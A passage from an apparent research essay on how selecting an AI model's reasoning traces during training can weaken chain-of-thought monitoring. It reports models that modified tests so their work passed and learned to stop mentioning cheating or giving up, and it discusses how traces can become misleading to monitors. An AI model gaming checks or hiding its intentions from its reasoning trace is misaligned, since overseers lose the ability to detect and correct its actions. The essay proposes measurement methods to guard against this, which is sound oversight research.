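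A model's control over its traces can also increase without anyone intending it. According to Nishimura-Gasparian, compliance on the same test rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its traces even better, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

### Two views of mild selection

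The argument for choosing traces by content starts from the claim that every training method puts some pressure on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding only the final output can still change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* shows that training with a monitor that saw only outputs still made the traces less informative. Two countermeasures reduced this effect in two of the three settings tested, without hurting performance. Since some pressure is unavoidable on this view, a single round of filtering seems to add little, and its benefits can be large. A filter that drops whole attempts also removes the bad actions in them, so the model may learn better behaviour as well as better wording.

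The opposing view is that traces are valuable because training has not targeted them. A fall in mentions of cheating is some evidence that a model cheats less if the developer has never selected traces based on those mentions. Such selection would be expected to reduce the mentions whether or not the cheating had stopped. Baker and colleagues add that it is hard to tell when traces have become misleading. They suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to avoid putting strong pressure on the traces.

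The evidence of harm comes from repeated pressure, and in Baker and colleagues' own results, mild pressure did better than none, at least early in training. But those results don't establish how much pressure still counts as mild. The opposing view is therefore stronger for behaviour that can be detected only in the traces, such as a hidden intention, than for behaviour that also shows in the model's actions.

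Giving up mostly belongs to the second kind. A developer can select for persistence by checking whether the model kept working, without filtering on what it says about the work. Suppose the model writes that the solution needs a thousand moves and then carries on. Keeping the whole trace in the loss teaches the model to persist without teaching it to hide the worry. Masking the worried sentence, as suggested earlier, makes the model less likely to learn the worry but also less likely to voice one that it has, because other traces continue without comment at the same point, and training on them lowers the probability of the masked sentence.

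### Measuring behaviour separately from its mention

The most useful check is to measure the behaviour without reading the trace. Baker and colleagues did this by undoing the model's changes to the tests and rerunning the originals. If the program passed the changed tests but failed the original ones, the model had cheated, whatever it had written. For giving up, a developer can record how much of the budget the model used, whether it edited any files, and whether it ran the checks the task required. The pre-commit-hook experiment counted give-ups this way.

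Measures that depend on the model's own words can make training look more successful than it was. The criterion Igbinedion and colleagues used for give-ups relies on the model's stated reason, so a model that had learned to quit without saying so would seem to have improved.

With both measurements, a developer can compare, before and after training, how often the behaviour occurs and what share of it goes unmentioned. If the behaviour becomes rarer and the unmentioned share stays the same, the selection has worked. If the unmentioned share rises, as it did at Google, the traces have become less informative, even if the behaviour is rarer. The comparison needs enough cases, because if training cuts a behaviour from 200 in 1,000 attempts to 10, even a large change in the unmentioned share could be due to chance.

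A control model helps identify the cause. It should train on the same number of traces from the same problems, with the traces chosen by outcome alone. Google's comparable run was such a control, and without it the fall in mentions might have seemed an ordinary effect of reinforcement learning.

The developer can also set aside certain tasks, never filter or edit their traces, and use them only for checking. Alternatively, the developer can leave a subject out of the selection criteria. For example, a developer who filters for persistence might never select on remarks about grading or tests, so that these remarks can still reveal cheating. The developer should also use one judge to choose the traces and a different one to monitor the model later, because training favours whatever the first judge fails to detect.

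Reserved traces are not fully protected, because the model writes them with the same parameters that training on the selected traces has changed. To check whether a trace still matters, a developer can delete it, or replace it with one from another attempt, and have the model answer again. If the model's behavior stays the same, the trace was not guiding it, however reasonable the trace sounds. This test works best on long problems, because a model may be able to answer easy ones without reasoning in writing first.
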